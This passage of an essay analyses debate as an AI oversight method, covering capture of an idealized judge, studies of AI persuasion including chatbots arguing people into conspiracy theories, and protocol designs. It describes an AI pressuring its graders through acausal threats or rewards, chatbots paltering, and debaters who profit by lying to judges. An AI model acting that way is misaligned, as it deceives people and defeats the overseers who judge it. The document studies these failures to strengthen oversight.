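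The remaining disagreement is about how urgent the problem is. Future AI systems will probably do far more work on it than people can do now, which is a reason to concentrate first on building systems that try to help their users at all. But a lot of damage could happen before those systems are good enough to help, and people who have already been corrupted might not ask for help.

People also disagree about whether the damage would last. In a discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, one participant doubts that there is much empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. The participant contrasts a rosy view, in which a few groups go wrong and competition weeds them out, with a pessimistic view, in which nearly every group would go wrong without competition. If the pessimistic view is right, protecting an ideal judge from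 competition also removes what would have corrected her.

### Frequency and permanence

A simple calculation shows how much depends on permanence. Let p be the chance that an argument captures her at any given step. If capture is permanent, the chance that it has happened within n steps is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p at one in a million, this is about 63% after a million steps. If she considers one argument a minute for sixteen hours a day, she reaches a million steps in less than three years.

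Now suppose that a captured mind recovers with chance r at each step. In the long run, captures and recoveries balance. If c is the share of time she spends captured, then p(1 − c) = rc, so

c = p/(p + r)

With r at one in 10,000, c is about 1%. It stays there however long she deliberates.

| Chance of capture per step | Chance of recovery per step | Captured after 1 million steps | After 10 million | After 100 million |
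|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 63% | Over 99.99% | Nearly certain |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | None | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Making permanent capture ten times rarer only gives her ten times as long before it probably happens. A modest chance of recovery protects her indefinitely, even if captures are more common, as long as nearly all of them are recoverable. If one in a hundred is permanent, the chance of permanent capture is one in a hundred million per step, and the cumulative chance again reaches 63% after a hundred million steps.

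The calculation assumes that she never gets better at resisting. If the chance of permanent capture starts at one in a million per step and halves every 100,000 steps, the chance that it ever happens is only about 13%. This might be realistic if she learns from near misses, but it would be too optimistic if the arguments she meets also become more sophisticated.

Recovery also helps only if she deliberates long enough to recover. Suppose she decides when to stop, and at each step she has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping, whether or not she is captured. About 1% of such deliberations end while she is captured. But a captured person may feel very sure that she has found the answer. If this raises her chance of stopping while captured to one in a hundred at each step, about half of all deliberations end while she is captured, because she is as likely to be captured as to finish normally,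 and once captured she almost always stops before she can recover.

A community changes both chances. Friends can persuade a captured member to change their mind, which raises r. But in a community of a thousand, a bad argument could capture any of the thousand members at each step, and the first member captured may recruit others.

### Telling insight from mind-hacking

These calculations assume that someone could check whether a deliberation has been captured. This is easy in arithmetic, which has independent standards of truth, but much harder when an experience changes only what a person values.

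One test for capture is whether the same method would have worked for any message. If a fiery speaker or a flickering pattern on a screen could have convinced a crowd of anything, the content of the message had little to do with the result. This is a good reason for suspicion, but many ordinary affections, such as love for a home town, would fail the same test. The usual objection to methods that work for any message is that they don't reliably lead to the truth, which doesn't apply if the right answer about values is whatever the person ends up believing.

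The test also misses influences that work *because* of their content. For example, a novel might regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether to read it. She now thinks it would brainwash her, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live. Checking the novel for errors would not help her decide, because it contains no false statements or faulty logic.

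Whether a deliberator would reject a route to changing her mind depends on how someone describes it, so defining corruption as a change by a route she would reject beforehand doesn't settle which changes are corrupt. Suppose the same book can be accurately described as a truthful novel or as the book that turns altruists into egoists. She wouldn't object to changing her mind by reading it under the first description, but she may well object to reading it under the second.

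She could learn more from an experiment with copies of herself. Some copies read the egoist novel and then an equally skilful novel in favour of altruism, and the others read them in the reverse order. If each copy believes whichever novel she read last, the skill of the writing is probably most of what persuades her. If every copy becomes an egoist in either order and stays one, the result is harder to interpret. Egoism might have the better case, or the egoist novel might leave its readers unable to change their minds even if altruism has the better case.

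A machine that produces bliss is a similar case. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good because it sends strong reward signals to their brains. Good food, travel and love also work through reward signals, so the machine seems to differ only in strength. Its users may have become addicted or may have discovered how good these experiences are. Keeping them away from the machine for a year would show whether the preference fades, but not which of these happened, because people get over some real loves and never get over some addictions.

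Anyone who specifies an ideal judge has to decide whether the judge reads the novel and enters the machine. The requirement that she have all relevant knowledge suggests that she should do both. Leaving the novel out protects her altruism from what might be a good argument, but including it makes her conclusion depend on one book.

### Threats from inside the idealization

Some threats would remain even if nobody showed the simulated person in Christiano's definition a bad argument. Once she realizes she is being simulated, she might stop taking the question seriously, or wonder who is running the simulation and try to please them. Sound reasoning could still lead her to return an answer that is useless to the people who wanted it.

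Selfishness becomes more dangerous once a person has an idealized copy. Ordinarily, a person's wish to be comfortable involves only her own comfort, but the copy can satisfy the same wish by looking after herself instead of the original. She could grade the AI on how well it treats her, and she could avoid unpleasant experiences that would have taught her something. The writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable method of interrogation but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. An ideal judge deciding about torture might need that experience, but she would have a strong reason to skip it.

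The AI that uses her answer could also try to influence it, since it would benefit if the deliberators made U easy to raise. It can't send them a message, but it could adopt a policy of rewarding them for choosing a convenient number or threatening them if they don't. They would discover this policy when they simulated the AI to grade it. This is sometimes called acausal influence, because it works through one side's predictions of the other rather than a signal between them. Nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of how to respond to such threats, or even of how to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining.

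The deliberators could protect themselves by taking no outside input and never simulating the AI, but then they couldn't grade the AI by watching it. They could refuse to deal with anything cleverer than themselves until they understood bargaining well enough to watch the AI safely. A careful group might manage this, but one careless member with an unlimited computer could ruin the attempt.

### How well AI persuades people

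Persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, usually within a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

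The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people's ratings relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

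The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win performance bonuses. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, at which point it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness.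 The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

This is a problem for anyone who has to reach a verdict quickly, and it gives some support to keeping debate statements short. It is less clearly a problem for the ideal judge. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour are too many to check, but a person with unlimited time could check them all. The advantage measured in the experiments depends partly on the shortage of time, which idealization removes.

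In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the effect can extend to behavior, at least when very little money is involved.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

An AI threatens a deliberation only if it can persuade people when it is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether it can in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

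Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it, which is not a significant difference. The standard version gave similar results. Participants in the experiment without safeguards rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger. Truth did have one advantage, which is that the chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one.

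Costello and colleagues then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. It remained about as effective at arguing against the theories, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering.

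Checking each statement separately would not catch this. An ideal judge has a better defence, because she knows the context that the chatbot left out. She would mainly be vulnerable to arguments that still persuade someone who has checked every claim and knows all the relevant facts. The egoist novel is an imaginary example of such an argument, and persuasion experiments on busy people with ordinary knowledge provide very little evidence about whether real ones exist.

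### How long the effects last

Capture depends most on whether persuasion lasts, and the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when they checked about four and a half months later.

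However, opinions do not seem to recover at a constant rate. If they did, and 14% of the effect was left after ten months, about 82% should be left after one month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with GPT-4o, found that only 36% to 42% was left by then. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small remainder fades slowly. The remainder is what would matter in a very long deliberation, but we cannot conclude much about it from the estimate of 1.9 points, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

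Many studies don't follow up with participants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), conversations with manipulative chatbots changed beliefs by an average of almost 16 points, but the researchers measured the change only immediately afterwards. The average also includes movement in either direction, so some of it may be ordinary fluctuation.

Corrections worked well too. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, after the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, the opposite of capture. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew that the chatbot had misled people. The participants in the ten-month study had also gone back to their ordinary lives, where they could talk to other people and read other things. An ideal judge in a protected environment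 might have neither a prompt, informed correction nor these outside influences.

None of these studies tested whether people's standards for judging arguments had changed, which would distinguish capture from an ordinary change of opinion. The closest evidence is about trust. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose after their conversations, and it rose slightly more among those the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in either direction. If trust itself causes this, each misleading conversation could make people easier to mislead in the next.

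This feedback would probably be weak. One misleading conversation raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation. A full standard deviation of trust was associated with a 5.4-point difference in how far the AI could move someone, so the AI would move someone about 1.8 points further in the next conversation. Even that estimate assumes that trust causes the difference, and it ignores any loss of trust when people learn that the chatbot misled them. Repeated conversations would be a better test. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks. Four weeks is long enough to look for a growing effect, though a captured deliberation might go on for centuries.

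## When debate is used to find where a long deliberation would end

People could use debate to find out where a long deliberation would end, even if the deliberation would drift or the judge would accept a bad argument along the way. Suppose the question is whether factory farming is acceptable, and the right answer is whatever the ideal judge would say after thinking for a thousand years. The debaters, Alice and Bob, could argue about what the ideal judge would believe in year 500, what she would read next, and how she would react. Or they could argue about factory farming itself and break the question into pieces that the actual judge can settle in a few minutes each, so that nobody has to think for long. These two uses of debate inherit different problems.

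### How much a quick judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support debate with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most some fixed power of the question's length in steps, such as the square. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The range of questions H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make.

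| Statements | Alice wins if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A fixed number n | she can win with n alternating moves | Σ<sub>n</sub>P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | she can win with that many moves | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy, which PSPACE contains. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long, as it can when the computer reuses its memory. So a judge who works quickly can, in theory, settle questions that she couldn't have worked out herself. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since they don't expect real machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

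Counting primes shows how it works. There are 25 primes below 100, and 15 of them are below 50. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 below 100 and 15 below 50. This implies that there are 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, so Bob disputes that half. Alice then has to split it the same way, and within seven rounds Bob can make her say that a specific composite number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check one number.

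### Finding one false step in 1,024

The same method works on a deliberation. Suppose it has 1,024 steps, and that the starting state s(0), the input at every step, and the rule F are fixed in advance. Alice describes the ideal judge's state of mind at step 1,024 and at step 512. If her account of the final state is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then describes the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds only one step is left. The actual judge checks whether F leads from s(t) to s(t+1).

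For example, Alice might describe the first 700 steps correctly and make up the rest. Bob accepts her account of step 512 and disputes the second half. Her account of step 768 is false, so the dispute narrows to steps 512–768, then to 640–768, then to 640–704. In the tenth round she has to defend the step from 700 to 701, the first one she made up.

Making the deliberation longer adds very little work for the judge. At one step a minute for sixteen hours a day, a thousand years comes to about 350 million steps, and 29 rounds of halving would narrow that to a single step. No one could read a whole state of mind, so the debaters would also have to narrow the dispute to a small part of it, as Irving and colleagues suggest for questions too large to show to a person. The debaters have a much harder job than the judge, because they need to know what the ideal judge would be thinking at each midpoint.

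Debate can't find where some deliberations would end, even with perfect debaters. Christiano's 2012 process relies on unlimited memory, while PSPACE contains only problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Just counting the primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup> would take 2<sup>100</sup> rounds of halving the range of numbers, or about a million trillion trillion rounds.

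### Valid steps and sane steps

The actual judge is like the amateur watching professionals play Go, who can check that each move is legal but not whether it is good. The judge can check that s(700) leads to s(701) under F, but this doesn't show that the step is a good one, because F is the rule by which the person deliberating changes her mind, and it includes her bad habits.

Suppose the ideal judge's values drift in one direction by 0.001 per step and nothing pulls them back, so that they have changed seriously after 1,024 steps. Alice reports the drifted view and can defend every step that led to it. If Bob reports the view the judge would have held without the drift, his account contains a false step, and Alice can find it. The honest equilibrium therefore rewards the debater who reports the drifted endpoint. The same is true of capture. If the egoist novel would turn the judge into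 an egoist at step 700, then "she becomes an egoist" is the true answer to the question about step 700.

The actual judge might reject such a step because it looks like a mistake to her. But she would then be applying her current standards, when the question was how someone with the standards of step 700 would react. If she did this regularly, the debaters would learn to report the endpoint of a deliberation in which nobody's standards ever change, which would prevent learning as well as drift.

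Path dependence does less harm if the question specifies the order of the inputs, because the question then has a single answer, however arbitrary. If the question leaves the order open, Alice can choose whichever order suits her. A better question would be whether the ideal judge reaches the same view in *every* order. Alice then names the view, Bob names an order that he thinks leads to a different one, and they use halving to settle what happens in that order.

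A similar question can test whether the deliberation ever settles. Alice names a step after which the ideal judge never changes her mind, and Bob tries to name a later step at which the judge does. If the judge alternates between two views, with each spell twice as long as the last, Bob can always find such a step, so an honest debater would say that the judge never settles. Even if Bob has to go a billion times further into the deliberation, the debate needs only about 30 more rounds.

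A question that excludes drift or capture is much harder to write. Asking whether every step was sane would not exclude drift, because drift consists of steps that each seem sane. In the case of the egoist novel, the debaters could agree on exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it was corruption. Narrowing the dispute to one step would not help the judge decide.

### When the steps involve chance

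Halving works only if the process is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always produce the same next state. Human thinking probably isn't deterministic, or at least nobody can predict it that exactly. Irving and colleagues point out that when each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose how the chance events turn out.

Suppose each step moves one of the ideal judge's values up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. After 1,024 steps, the value is typically about 0.32 from where it began. Alice could describe a deliberation in which every step goes up and the value ends 10.24 higher. The probability of this is about 1 in 10<sup>308</sup>, but Bob can't point to a false step, because each one had an even chance of going up.

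He could object here that there are no downward steps, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such an obvious sign exists in general. Another solution is to fix all the random numbers as part of the question. That makes the process deterministic again, but real debaters probably couldn't learn to predict where it leads, especially if small differences grow quickly.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) stops Alice from choosing how chance events turn out. Its debates are doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Alice writes out the whole argument and, wherever it depends on human judgment, states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then produce a random number that neither controls. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole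 part, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3. The answer counts as yes if the result is no greater than Alice's probability.

Bob can stop the debate at any point to challenge a probability. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study, claiming that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study. Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them agree it is flawed.

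She can still cheat by small amounts. In a deliberation of 10,000 steps, she could claim that each step has a 55% chance of going up when the true chance is 50%. This creates a lean of 0.001 per step and moves the value by 10. The judge would need about 400 human answers to a single question to have a good chance of noticing. If she claims 50.5% instead, the value still moves by 1, and the judge would need about 40,000 answers.

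Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the process can be to the human probabilities. If shifting those probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the number of human answers the judge needs grows as K². The method stops saving work once K grows as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

In the toy models of drift, whether a deliberation passes this test depends on whether something pulls the value back as it drifts. By default, the value has an even chance of ending above where it started. Without a pull, raising the probability of each upward step from 50% to 51% raises that chance to about 98% after 10,000 steps. K is then about 0.8 times the square root of the number of steps, which is just where the savings disappear. With a pull of one percent per step, the same change raises the chance only to about 61%, and K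 stays at about 11 however long the deliberation runs. So a long deliberation takes little work to judge if something keeps pulling the person back, even if it pulls her toward the wrong view.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a constant amount of human judgment can replace "extremely extensive human reflection" whenever that much reflection could have verified the answer. They mean reflection in which people could check a very long argument piece by piece. No one would have to think for a thousand years and then judge the last piece by standards that the earlier pieces had changed.

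### Many copies who each think briefly

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano describes an ideal made entirely of short pieces of thinking. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates the answer she would give to any question she asks it. The imitated person has the same machine, so in effect she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and says it is the best precise model he has of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also "a pretty problematic model".

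Suppose each copy thinks for an hour and asks ten smaller questions, and there are six levels of copies below the person at the top. The tree contains 1,111,111 people and about 127 years of thinking, but nobody thinks for more than an hour.

Debate can explore a tree like this without building it. Alice answers the main question and the ten smaller ones, Bob picks the answer he thinks is wrong, and after six rounds they reach a question that one person can answer alone. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into parts and an AI system answers them. An advantage of debate is that nobody has to think of good subquestions in advance. To find the best of a thousand vacation destinations, Bob only has to name a better one than Alice did, while a tree of people who compare two destinations at a time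 needs about ten levels.

Every copy starts from s(0), so nobody's values have centuries to drift. Small biases can still compound on the way from bottom to top, but any route passes through only seven people. If each raised a figure by 10 percent, the final figure would be about twice what it should be, compared with 117 times after the fifty rounds in the jury example.

This protection disappears if the copies pass along a changing state of mind. For example, one copy could write, "Here are my notes after 300 hours of thought. What would I think after one more?" A deep enough tree can carry out any computation in PSPACE, so it can simulate one person thinking for a very long time, including any drift. Whether it does so depends on how people break up the question.

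Capture is also still possible. A captured copy has only an hour to do damage, but there are more than a million copies. If a bad argument has a one-in-a-million chance of capturing each copy, it has about a 67% chance of capturing at least one. This may not matter if the captured copy passes up a number, which the copy above her can compare with other answers. If she passes up the argument itself, it will probably also work on the copy above, since they are the same person, and it could spread to the top.

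The tree removes some order effects, because no copy has to stand by another's commitments, but the conflicts behind those effects remain. Three copies might each report one of the conflicting beliefs about the suit and the drowning child to the person at the top, who has an hour to decide which to reject. Her choice may depend on which answer she reads first. It may also depend on how she divided up the question, which is a new kind of path dependence.

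An HCH tree with a fixed number of levels always finishes, but one with no bottom level may not have a definite answer. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* points out that the definition only requires HCH's answers to be self-consistent, and that many sets of answers probably meet this condition, including some weird ones. For example, if the person passed every question on unchanged and repeated the answer she got back, any answer would be consistent.

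Short deliberation also has a drawback, because an hour is too little time to learn a new subject, get over a prejudice, or live with a decision long enough to regret it.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In both uses of debate, Bob has to find the error when Alice lies. The obfuscated arguments problem is that he sometimes can't, even when they both know there is one.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he guesses wrong, he disputes a true statement and loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen,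 Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also appeared unplanned in earlier experiments.

Something similar could happen with a deliberation. Alice might claim that the ideal judge would come to approve of factory farming after ten centuries, and give a plausible account of each century. Bob might have good general reasons to doubt the conclusion but no idea which century she has wrong. In the halving protocol he can always tell which one it is, because he can work out the whole deliberation himself.

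In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each part of Alice's argument instead of having to find the error. Alice then has to pick a part where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten statements is false, neither of them knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one she picks is probably true, in which case he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she then breaks that statement into ten parts in the same way, he is off by at most about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from such an argument.

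Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work this well on average, with not much more computing power than Alice has. The proof requires each claim to have only a few parts, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. Three of the researchers found and corrected a mistake in one of the definitions in an earlier version of the paper.

The rule also helps a dishonest Bob, who can attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that can withstand some doubt. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. An argument with a lower ρ withstands doubt better.

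| What the conclusion depends on | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| One known fact | 1 |
| A majority of many papers, when two thirds support it | 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 50 support it | 50 |
| Every one of 1,024 steps | 1,024 |

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes debate less useful but doesn't make it easier for a liar to win.

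A step-by-step account of a deliberation is as unstable as an argument can be, because one hidden error anywhere can ruin it. Dividing it into halves doesn't help. Each claim has only two parts, so ρ is 2, but there are ten levels, and the difficulty doubles at each one until it reaches 1,024 again. Li and colleagues proved a limit for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box, and it applies here. By their formula, Bob and the judge would together have to submit at least 820 of the 1,024 steps to human judgment to be right nine times out of ten. The halving protocol needs to submit only one because it assumes that Bob already knows where the error is.

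The problem remains if Bob is removed and a single AI system proves its answers to the judge, as in Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). Li and colleagues explain that this method works if the result holds despite errors in a small share of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a form of stability, and human judgment seems unlikely to meet the second.

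### Whether a path-dependent deliberation is stable

Research on stability has dealt with examples such as checking code and counting scientific papers. Applying it to path-dependent deliberation is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

A deliberation can be stable even when a small difference in order has a large effect on its endpoint. The reader who dismisses distant views ends up near 0.9 or 0.1, depending only on which author she reads first. This is extreme path dependence, but her endpoint depends on one known fact, so ρ is 1. A 1% doubt about which book she opened first creates a 1% doubt about where she ends up, and Bob knows exactly what to check.

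Instability comes from having many places where a single error would change the result. Suppose a deliberation has a thousand forks like those Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents faced, with nothing to favour one revision over another. If getting any one of them wrong would change the final answer, ρ is 1,000. This could easily be true of someone who thinks for centuries and keeps building on her earlier conclusions. A deliberation can also be unstable without being path-dependent, as with the count of 50 papers out of 99, which comes out the same in any order.

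Alice needs only one stable argument, and she is most likely to find one if early events stop mattering. For the reader who moves halfway toward each book, Alice only has to establish the last ten or so readings. A strong pull has a similar effect, because Alice can argue that the ideal judge would end up near the same view from almost any starting point. If most orders of reading lead to one conclusion, she could also claim just that, and let Bob pick an order at random to check. That claim would be stable, but checking even one order might mean checking a long chain of steps.

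If this inference is right, the result of a debate about an unstable deliberation depends on what the debaters can compute. Debaters who can work out every step would report one endpoint with complete confidence, even if a different choice at any of a thousand forks would have led to a different one. In prover-estimator debate between debaters with ordinary computing power, an honest Alice might be unable to establish any endpoint, including the true one. Getting no answer seems better than relying on one that a thousand arbitrary choices produced.

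### Philosophical progress and the polynomial hierarchy

Wei Dai worries that methods like debate will speed up some kinds of intellectual progress much more than others. In his analogy, they favour problems low in the polynomial hierarchy, where checking a proposed answer takes little or no back-and-forth. Philosophical progress may depend mostly on problems much higher in the hierarchy or outside it. Or it may be possible to turn philosophical questions into problems low in the hierarchy, but nobody knows how. In any of these cases, AI systems trained with these methods would advance technology faster than people's understanding of what to do with it.

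The PSPACE result doesn't remove the worry, even though PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy. The result assumes perfect debaters and allows longer debates for longer questions, but real debates will have to be short. It also assumes that H can recognise the right answer at the end of a line of argument. For primes, H is a simple test. Nobody has a similar test for what people owe to distant strangers, and complexity classes don't strictly apply to problems that no one has defined.

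Irving and colleagues also point out that a good argument may rely on a way of reasoning that people have not yet learned. A debater would first have to convince the judge that this reasoning is sound, which may be impossible. A judge in 1600 would have had trouble with any argument that relied on probability theory, which mathematicians had not yet developed. Philosophy may need new concepts of this kind more often than engineering does, because an engineer can show that a bridge stands up without explaining the theory behind it.

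There are reasons to be less worried. Irving and colleagues suggest that looking for reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think, and that people don't do enough of it, so training for debate might also make an AI system better at philosophy. Dai's worry also depends partly on what debate is compared with. AI systems that advance technology faster than philosophy could be worse than no AI but still much better than unaligned AI.

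Still, his worry points to a real conflict between the two uses of debate. A tree of short judgments guards against drift by keeping every copy of her close to the values and concepts she has today. If a question needs concepts that take a century to develop, those copies may never answer it well. Someone who thinks for the whole century might answer it well, but the debaters would then have to predict her conclusion, including the effects of anything that went wrong along the way.

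## When the judge of an actual debate is swayed by order or persuasion

Even if the debaters could work out exactly what the ideal judge would think after a thousand years, they would still have to convince the actual judge in a few minutes. The order in which she hears their arguments may change her verdict, just as order changes people's judgments about trolley cases. A short debate can therefore be path-dependent even if the ideal judge would reach the same conclusion by any path.

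### The last word

Suppose the true side of a question has an argument of strength 3 and the false side has one of strength 2. Each side gives one speech, and the judge then picks the side that seems stronger. By then the earlier speech has faded in her memory, so she multiplies its strength by a weight w between 0 and 1.

| | True side's score | False side's score | The truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
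| True side speaks last | 3 | 2w | Always |
| True side speaks first | 3w | 2 | Only if w is above 2/3 |

At w = 0.5, the true side wins 3 to 1 if it speaks last and loses 1.5 to 2 if it speaks first, so whoever speaks last wins. When w is above 2/3, the true side wins in either order.

Adding rounds doesn't fix this. Suppose the sides alternate, each speech makes a new point as strong as that side's earlier ones, and each speech counts w times as much as the one after it. If both sides speak equally often and the false side speaks last, the ratio of the honest side's score to the false side's is still 3w to 2. An unequal number of speeches matters more. If the false side speaks before and after the honest side, it scores 2 + 2w² to the honest side's 3w, so it wins for every w.

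Some judges may instead give more weight to the first account they hear, because it shapes how they understand the rest. In that case w is above 1. If the side arguing for the truth speaks last, it scores 3 against 2w and loses when w is above 1.5.

### When honesty stops paying

In this setup, Alice and Bob each choose their own answer. Alice speaks first and Bob last, and the judge declares a tie if both debaters give the same answer, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows.

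| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Result at w = 0.5 | Result at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Tie | Tie |
| True | False | Bob wins, 2 to 1.5 | Alice wins, 2.4 to 2 |
| False | True | Bob wins, 3 to 1 | Bob wins, 3 to 1.6 |
| False | A different falsehood | Bob wins, 2 to 1 | Bob wins, 2 to 1.6 |

At w = 0.8, Alice does best by telling the truth whatever Bob does, and Bob then does best by agreeing with her, which is the honest equilibrium. At w = 0.5, two honest debaters are not in equilibrium, because Bob can turn a tie into a win by lying. Alice loses to any answer that differs from hers, so she has no reason to be honest either. Drawing lots for the speaking order after they have chosen their answers would make the game fair to the debaters, but an honest debater would beat a liar only half the time.

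The judge's instructions can also give one speaker an advantage. If the judge has to accept any point that nobody has answered, Bob can save his worst arguments for the end, when Alice can't reply. A judge may also have a sensible reason to favour Alice. If training has worked, Alice will already have given the true answer, so Bob is probably lying if he disagrees. A judge who knows this will side with Alice whenever the judge can't tell who is right. But then Alice can win those debates with a lie, and the judge no longer has a reason to trust Alice.

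Speaking order can matter even if the judge has no bias toward earlier or later arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one lying, argue about which handwritten digit was in an image. They took turns revealing six pixels in total to a judge, which was a simple image-recognition program. The judge saw all the revealed pixels together, so it could not favour early or late ones. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of games moving second and 87.4% moving first. Without that commitment, it won 81.5% and 67.4%. Moving second helps because the player can respond to what the other has revealed.

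### Which speaker real judges favour

The experiment by Liu and colleagues on jargon and padding also provides evidence about speaking order. Each participant read a debate between two AI systems about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides first presented facts, then made their arguments, then rebutted each other. The same side went first in all three stages, so its opponent always had the last word.

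Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so about three in five sided with the first speaker, whether or not it was right. This order effect is the opposite of the one in the last-speaker example and corresponds to a w above 1.

If these rates held in training, the first speaker would have a reason to lie. Against an honest opponent, it would win 59% of the time by lying, while agreeing would give it a tie, which is worth half a win. The second speaker would win only 37% of the time by lying against an honest opponent, so it would do better to agree.

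However, Liu and colleagues used only four mystery stories. The true side went first in two of them and second in the other two, and the researchers never swapped the order within a story. If the two stories in which the truth went first were easier, that could explain some or all of the gap. Having 369 judges doesn't solve this problem, because they all judged the same four stories.

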